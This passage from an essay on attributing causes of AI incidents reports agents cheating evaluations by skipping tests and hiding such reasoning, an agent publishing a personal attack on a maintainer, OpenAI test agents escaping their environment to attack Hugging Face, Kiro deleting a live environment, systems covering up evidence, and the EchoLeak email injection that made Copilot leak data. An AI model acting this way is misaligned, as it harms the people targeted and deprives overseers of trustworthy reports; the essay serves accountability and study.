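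A chain of thought is more useful because the model writes it before acting. Ezell and colleagues cite 2025 research by Baker and colleagues in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning showed it planning to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests of its program. Baker and colleagues also found that penalizing models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide it. So when a chain of thought contains nothing suspicious, an investigator needs to know whether the developer trained the model on what its reasoning should look like, and outsiders usually can't tell.

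*Model Incrimination* uses the chain of thought only to suggest explanations. The researchers built six test environments in which models did something worrying. They read the models' reasoning for possible causes, then changed the environment to see whether the behavior changed. They could not look up the true cause of any action, so they relied on independent experiments pointing to the same explanation.

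Such experiments can make a model look better or worse than it first did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects cases where the model came to look better, while Anthropic's resampling made Mythos 5 look worse.

### Why more screenshots may not help

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. For two competing explanations, A and B:

new odds of A against B = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true)

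Suppose an outsider without the shoe shop's records is trying to explain why its help desk insulted a customer. She thinks either the shop's instructions or the model's training made the help desk rude, and that training is three times as likely. Her odds for the instructions are 1 to 3, a probability of 25 percent. The numbers in this example are invented.

She then sees a screenshot of an insult. Under either explanation, the help desk insults 40 percent of annoyed customers, so the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1 and her odds stay at 1 to 3. Fifty more such screenshots would not change her odds, because each one multiplies them by 1. They might persuade her that the problem is common, but they would not help her tell whether the shop caused it.

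Next she rents the same model directly from the AI company, without the shop's instructions, and replays the customer's conversation five times. All five answers are polite. If training is to blame, each answer had a 60 percent chance of being polite, so the chance of five in a row was 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. If the instructions are to blame, and the model alone is assumed to insult people 1 percent of the time, the chance was 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent. The second figure is about 12 times the first, so her odds that the instructions are to blame, which were 1 to 3, rise to about 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

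An unannounced model update could make this test much less informative. Suppose she thinks that, if training caused the insults, there is a 30 percent chance that the AI company corrected the model before her test. The chance of five polite answers under the training explanation then rises from 8 percent to about 34 percent (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.08), and her final odds are only about even. Her evidence would be much stronger if she also replayed the conversation with the shop's instructions on the same day. If the insults came back, an update could not explain the difference between the two sets of answers.

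### An AI agent's attack on a programmer, February 2026

The same reasoning helps with a case where an unusual amount of evidence became public. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a small performance improvement from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. The account appeared to belong to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own for long periods. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The agent went by the name MJ Rathbun, and Mossdorf notes in *WTF* that its profile described it as a crustacean.

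Shambaugh downloaded the account's activity from GitHub. He reports in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack on him 8 hours into that stretch. A person could hardly have kept this up, so the record is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't show whether someone had told the software to attack him. The agent's own account was little help, because in one comment it wrote that its operator had given it guidance to stop wasting effort on arguments, but also seemed to claim that it was its own operator.

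The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. They described the project as a social experiment and said they had mostly sent short messages, such as "respond how you want". They denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared.

The operator also released the agent's persona file, called SOUL.md, which The Shamblog reprints. OpenClaw gives the model a file like this in each session, so it works much like a system prompt. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech, and not back down when it is right. It also includes an instruction not to be an asshole, and nothing in it calls for attacks on anyone. Like the old instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's posts, it describes a combative character and leaves the details of its behavior to the model.

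Shambaugh gave odds for three explanations:

- **75 percent:** the agent wrote and published the post without the operator ordering or approving it.
- **20 percent:** the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it.
- **5 percent:** there was no autonomous agent, and a person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it.

The 59-hour record is strong evidence against the third explanation but barely helps decide between the first two, because an agent acting on its own could leave the same timestamps as one that had received a single angry message from its operator. Shambaugh had other reasons to favor the first. The agent later apologized and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to provoke people. The attack also stayed online after the apology, which suggests that nobody was supervising the agent.

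Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. The persona file that the operator released matched most of a copy the agent had posted, but the operator could also post to the agent's blog, so the two copies are not independent. The person who made the denial had an obvious reason to do so. One commenter on the post thought the attack's tone was too different from the agent's other writing and suspected that a person had been directing it.

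Even if the agent acted alone, it is unclear who made its persona file combative. OpenClaw's default version includes text inviting the agent to edit the file, and the operator claimed not to know when the lines about free speech and not backing down had appeared. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others read like a model's prose. Shambaugh guessed that both had contributed. The file is a configuration cause either way, but the model may have written part of its own configuration. Earlier versions of the file, which Shambaugh had asked to see, could settle who wrote the combative lines.

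How much training contributed is harder to determine because the operator had switched between models from several companies and did not say which one wrote the post. An outsider could still give several likely models the published file and the rejected code a hundred times each, then repeat the test with OpenClaw's default file. If attacks were common with Rathbun's file and rare with the default one, the file would be a likely cause, and the operator's denial would be more believable. If no model wrote such a post even with Rathbun's file, it would be more likely that the operator directly ordered the post.

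Shambaugh considered the exact explanation less important than many people did, because either way, personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace. The explanation matters more for prevention, since changing the persona file would not stop an operator who wants to attack someone.

### Which records an investigation needs

Ezell and colleagues want developers and operators to keep the kind of records that are missing in Shambaugh's case. Their framework divides the causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and lists the records that can reveal each.

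System factors include training, the system prompt, and the scaffolding (the program that passes text and commands between the model and its tools). Contextual factors include an ambiguous or impossible task, a tool that is broken or too powerful, and a web page with false information or hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are the agent's visible mistakes, though the researchers use the term without assuming that an agent thinks as people do.

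Many records reveal only one kind of factor. Users' messages, retrieved web pages and information about the agent's tools can reveal contextual factors. System documentation and change logs can reveal system factors. Only a few records, such as those of the agent's actions and chain of thought, can help identify all three kinds.

A system factor can be a training cause or a configuration cause, so an investigator who finds one still has to work out which it is. The change log is particularly useful for this. Ezell and colleagues want it to record changes to the training data, feedback and methods, as well as to the scaffolding and other parts of the system. If each change were dated, an investigator could at least see which ones came just before an incident.

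They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data without any action by the user. Public notices explained the attack but not why the model followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's, which could be a capability limit. Or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway, which would point to training. To determine which happened, the researchers want logs of what Copilot read and did, its reasoning, and a record of its defenses before and after the fix.

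Such records are often private, and many are not kept for long. Ezell and colleagues propose that public incident reports should include redacted logs and that investigators should receive fuller ones on request. In 2025 Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. It had agreements with some business customers to store nothing. The complaint about "Sidney" in India went largely unnoticed for almost three months, so a 30-day policy would have deleted the original logs before the complaint drew much attention.

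Investigators may also have to check whether the logs have been altered. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior. It wanted developers to treat the tools that record their agents' actions as critical security systems and protect them accordingly.

### What METR wants investigators to have

Records alone seldom show how training produced a behavior. On July 28, 2026, METR published a proposal for outside investigations of serious incidents, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes. METR wants investigators to establish what happened, what drove the model's behavior and whether particular training runs had reinforced it. They should also judge whether the developer's planned repairs would address the cause. This could take weeks or months, and METR lists five kinds of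 access:

- **Running the models.** Investigators could reproduce the behavior in similar situations and run counterfactual tests.
- **Full transcripts or the original environments.** These would let them reconstruct the incident, including the parts that a developer's summary leaves out.
- **Interviews with staff.** Employees may know why the company made a change or dismissed a warning, which no log records.
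- **Searches of the training data.** A model could read through training episodes and count how often something similar had happened, much as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.
- **Retraining without the suspected data.** Such an ablation would show whether the data had contributed to the behavior.

Retraining gives the most direct evidence that training caused a behavior. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Adding more artificial documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave noticeably more. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

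This experiment lends some support to the theory that Bing's chatbot was acting out stories about rebellious machines, because it shows that training a model on text about AI can affect how it behaves. But the experiment added large amounts of specially written text to fairly small models. To test the theory directly, Microsoft or OpenAI would have to pretrain Bing's model again without the stories, at enormous cost. Repeating only the later stages of training is cheaper, and would have been enough to test OpenAI's explanations of ChatGPT's flattery and its mentions of goblins.

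### The terms of the outside inquiry at OpenAI

The day after METR published its proposal, an outside inquiry began at OpenAI. Earlier that month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI gave access to two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the inquiry.

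OpenAI had planned to host the researchers on its premises for two days but invited them back twice, for a total of six days. It let them talk to its staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. The transcripts were too much for three people to read, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between June 26 and July 13, although almost all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. Greenblatt's summary gives the period as July 7 to 13. The researchers had to answer seven questions about the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had gone, whether the company's planned repairs would help, and related behavior during training, which OpenAI had traced back to May.

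The researchers received much of the access to transcripts and interviews that METR had asked for, but not what they needed to look for a training cause. Their agreed questions did not cover how training had shaped the models. They also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. They therefore could not replay the model's transcripts with one detail changed, as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5.

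OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased others. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

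Critics argued that the inquiry was not independent, because OpenAI had chosen the period and the questions, could censor the result and could decline to invite the researchers back. Some wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Defenders thought the report was much better than the company's own account alone, and pointed out that OpenAI had supplied more data when the first sets proved inadequate.

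Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. They also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. The restriction on questions probably kept more information from the public than the redactions did, because the researchers could warn readers if OpenAI removed something important but could not report on causes they had no chance to investigate.

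OpenAI's own report did not include the prompt the company had given the agents, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Other researchers would need the prompt to test whether its wording contributed to the agents' behavior, or whether another company's model would have behaved similarly.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving outsiders access before anything goes wrong. Apollo, which tests AI models for developers, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model can miss problems that arise much earlier. Apollo has a stake in this, since it has been taking steps to become such an evaluator. But its argument fits the OpenAI case, where the related behavior began in May and the outside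 researchers arrived at the end of July.

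## What developers stand to gain or lose by an explanation

Few outsiders get even the limited access that OpenAI gave in July 2026, so the public usually depends on the developer's own explanation. Developers have reasons to prefer some explanations to others.

### What each explanation costs

A configuration cause is usually the least damaging for a developer to admit. The developer can soon announce that the problem is over. The explanation also reassures customers who use the same model elsewhere. If the fault was in Grok's instructions on X, a business that runs Grok with its own instructions has little reason to leave. The main drawback is that the developer looks careless, since people will ask who approved the change and why nobody tested it.

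A developer stands to lose more by admitting a training cause. Rolling back the update is the quickest remedy, but it also undoes anything else the update improved. Customers may also start to doubt other products built on the same weights or data, with some reason, since GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins came from an earlier model's training.

Developers who blame a capability limit can avoid admitting a mistake, because competitors' models have limits too. When Google said that language models sometimes give nonsensical responses, it was describing the whole industry. But this explanation lowers expectations and offers no date for a fix, which is awkward for a company that advertises its chatbot as a study aid.

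A developer shifts responsibility away from its model and its management when it blames users, as Microsoft did with Tay, or a rogue employee, as xAI did in February 2025. The benefit may not last, because a trick that worked for one user will work for others, and a company whose staff can rewrite a chatbot's instructions unnoticed has a problem with its controls.

Google and xAI worded their statements to separate the product from the model. Raghavan wrote that the Gemini app was "separate from Search, our underlying AI models, and our other products". Three days after launching Grok 4, xAI called its July 2025 update "independent of the underlying language model". Google's distinction was probably fair, but xAI's statement left out the role of Grok's training.

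### The first explanations compared

Each delay below is counted from the first day the fault is known to have reached users. For Bing, that is the day it launched, and for the goblins, the day GPT-5.1 launched.

| Case | First explanation | Delay | Did it clear the model? | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Long sessions confused the model, and it copied users' tone | 8 days | No | None |
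| Gemini's pictures, 2024 | A design for users worldwide missed historical nuance | 12 days | Not addressed | Two days later, Google added excessive caution and set the app apart from its models |
| ChatGPT's gibberish, 2024 | A software bug in choosing words | About 1 day | Yes | None |
| Gemini's "Please die", 2024 | Language models sometimes give nonsensical replies | A few days | No | None |
| ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | Too much focus on short-term feedback | 5 days | No | Three days later, several training changes combined |
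| Grok on South Africa, 2025 | An unauthorized change to the system prompt | About 1 day | Yes | None |
| Grok on Hitler, 2025 | Grok was too compliant with users | 1 day | No | Three days later, xAI blamed old instructions and Musk blamed the foundation model |
| Claude's serving faults, 2025 | A faulty software rollout | About 25 days | Yes | By September 17, three separate faults |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Hidden reasoning looked like missing reasoning | About a month | Yes | On April 23, three changes to the software |
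| Creature metaphors, 2025–26 | A reward for the Nerdy personality | Over 5 months | No | None |
| Claude's break-ins, 2026 | Mainly a faulty test setup | Given on disclosure | Mostly | Biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
| Amazon's Kiro outage, 2025 | User error and misconfigured access | About two months | Yes | None |

Half of the first explanations wholly or mostly cleared the model. That alone does not show bias, because some of them were right. For example, the evidence for the serving faults is good, but Anthropic withdrew its main argument about the break-ins.

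Even an honest developer may favor a configuration explanation, because reporters want an answer on the first day and a log of recent changes is often all the engineers have by then. Tracing a model's habit to a reward signal takes longer because it requires audits and experiments.

### Amazon and Kiro

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon both uses and sells. In February 2026, the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* linked it to an outage at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Engineers had let Kiro change a system that shows customers their cloud costs. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also described an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, an older AI tool.

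Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. The company had already told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorization by default, that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that AI tools were involved only by coincidence.

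The newspaper relied mostly on unnamed employees. It also reported that Amazon had posted an internal postmortem about the outage. Some employees were skeptical of AI tools and of the company's target that 80 percent of its developers use them weekly, so they may have been inclined to blame Kiro. Amazon presumably had the logs and permission records but published none. It said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no error rates.

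The two sides disagreed mainly about the earlier incident. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon, so the company was disputing only its location.

In its rebuttal, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Kiro could not have done so without the excessive permissions, which were a configuration cause, but those permissions do not explain why it chose to. Gizmodo granted that a person could have made the same error, but pointed out that an AI agent had made it. Amazon's explanation does not address whether Kiro was unable to foresee the outage, which would be a capability limit, or whether training had made it too ready to start over.

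Amazon could have tested its claim that any tool might have caused the outage. It could have given Kiro the same task and permissions a hundred times in a copy of the system, then done the same with other agents and some engineers. If most of them also deleted the environment, the permissions would be the main explanation, but if only Kiro did, Amazon would have had to look at the model. Amazon's fix, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, would help in either case.

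The "user" blamed in this case was Amazon's own engineer, so the blame stayed inside the company but moved away from a product it sells. GeekWire noted that Amazon sells agents to AWS customers, which makes stories about AI-caused outages especially unwelcome.

A similar dispute followed in March. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that someone had deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. The editor may have been hiding an embarrassing fact or correcting a mistake.

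In its reply, Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". Amazon also said in the reply that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The tool's advice contributed to the incident, as did the wiki and the engineer, so "unrelated" is an overstatement.

People with no financial stake in an AI tool also blame user error. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev lost a website's live database while using Claude Code. The agent was wrong about what was safe to delete because of a setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev blamed himself for relying on the agent too much and removing safety checks.

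### Who takes the blame for an automated system

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall, by accident or by design, on a person who had little control over the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology's reputation.

Elish compared histories of well-known accidents with official reports and news coverage. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Headlines still attributed the accident mainly to human error, and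 even the presidential commission, which recognized the wider problems, wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

The AWS engineer fits this description only partly. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, the engineer could apparently have kept Kiro's default of asking first. But employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and management was pressing everyone to use the tools. Elish studied a few famous accidents, which can show that blame sometimes shifts in this way but not how often.

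### What shareholder letters show

Researchers have studied many more explanations in companies' financial reports. Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, analyzed letters to shareholders in 208 annual reports from Singapore. Companies tended to credit themselves for good results and blame circumstances for bad ones, as in an American study from 1983.

Such a pattern can arise without any wish to deceive. Managers plan for success, so when results are bad, they tend to look for a cause outside the plan. Tsang's data supported this kind of explanation much more strongly than image management, though Tsang thought the result might partly reflect a cultural difference in how people explain events. AI developers could make the same honest mistake. For example, engineers who have tested a model for months may first suspect a recent change.

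*Are Seemingly Self-Serving Attributions in Earnings Press Releases Plausible?* (Kimbrough and Wang, 2014) examines how investors responded to the explanations in 94 companies' earnings releases from 1999 to 2005, using share prices over the three days around each release. Kimbrough and Wang rated an excuse as more plausible if many competitors also had bad news and if the company's earnings usually moved with those of its industry and the market. Accounting Today reports that, for companies with an average negative surprise, shares fell 5.11 percent relative to the market after the least plausible excuses and 1.42 percent after the most plausible.

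The investors' skepticism seems to have been justified, because the plausibility ratings also helped predict how long an earnings surprise would last. The Smith School of Business' *Cutting Through the Spin* (2014) gives an example of a poor excuse: many companies blamed the attacks of September 11, 2001, for disappointing earnings that had other causes.

Outsiders can also check an explanation of a chatbot's behavior by looking at competitors' chatbots, often without access to the developer's records. For example, Microsoft's claim that long conversations confuse a model would be more convincing if ChatGPT had also threatened people in long conversations.

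### Admissions that cost the developer something

An incentive does not show that an explanation is false. It means that a developer might give the explanation whether or not it was true, so hearing it should change people's minds only a little. Suppose that half of all incidents have a configuration cause and half a training cause. Developers blame configuration in 95 percent of the first group and in 60 percent of the second, and blame training in the rest. (These numbers are invented.)

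- If a developer blames configuration, the probability that it is right is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or 61 percent.
- If it blames training, the probability that it is right is 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05), or 89 percent.

Developers do not always protect their models when they explain an incident. OpenAI twice blamed its own training, for the flattery and for the goblins. Anthropic's revised account of the break-ins is stronger evidence, because the company replaced a convenient explanation with a damaging one and published the experiments that undermined the first.

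However, developers can also gain from candor. Salancik and Meindl compared 18 years of annual reports and found that managers of companies with unstable performance claimed responsibility for both good and bad results more often than managers of stable companies. They concluded that the managers of unstable companies did this to seem in control. A developer that says "our reward signal did this, and we have removed it" also sounds more in control than one that calls its model unpredictable.

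Some admissions also carry more risk than others. The goblins were harmless and funny, and the flattery was so visible that OpenAI had to withdraw the model anyway. Anthropic risked more, but it presents itself as a safety-minded company and would have lost credibility if outside investigators had found the faults first. By September it could also point to newer models that behaved better in most of its tests. These circumstances don't make the admissions less accurate, but they do mean the companies had something to gain from making them.

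### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Act set August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission can start imposing fines. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that calls for a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and the final one within 60 days after the incident is resolved, which gives a company time to correct a hasty first explanation.

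Serious incidents under the Act include those involving a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. The gibberish and goblin incidents would not qualify. The reports also go to the regulator, so the public may never learn the cause.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires less. Developers of the most advanced models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but the report can be a short, plain statement of what happened and need not name a cause. Most categories of incident also require death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks from a developer's models may matter more for explanations, as may its protection for employees who report such dangers.

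Lawsuits can discourage candor because a company's statement about the cause of an incident can become evidence, whereas American federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that a product was defective. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI answered that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, which is both a legal defense and a public explanation.

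A new EU directive makes it riskier for developers to stay silent about an incident. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they can presume that the product was defective.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to check developers' explanations against their internal records. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the agency's investigation on September 30, and a spokesperson later confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from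 AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a company could face action from the agency if it told customers one thing about an incident while its engineers had found another. The subpoenas request evidence and do not accuse either company of breaking the law.

Curi also reports that a federal task force, which the FTC's chairman helps lead, has announced that AI companies must immediately report and remedy incidents. On the day the FTC sent the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

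OpenAI and Anthropic have both faced government investigations while planning stock market listings. Several states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety in June, when it was preparing its offering (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on October 26, the day the company was pitching its shares (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A company selling shares has even more to lose by admitting that its main product learned something dangerous in training. But securities law forbids it to mislead investors about facts that matter to them, and the cause of a serious incident could be such a fact.
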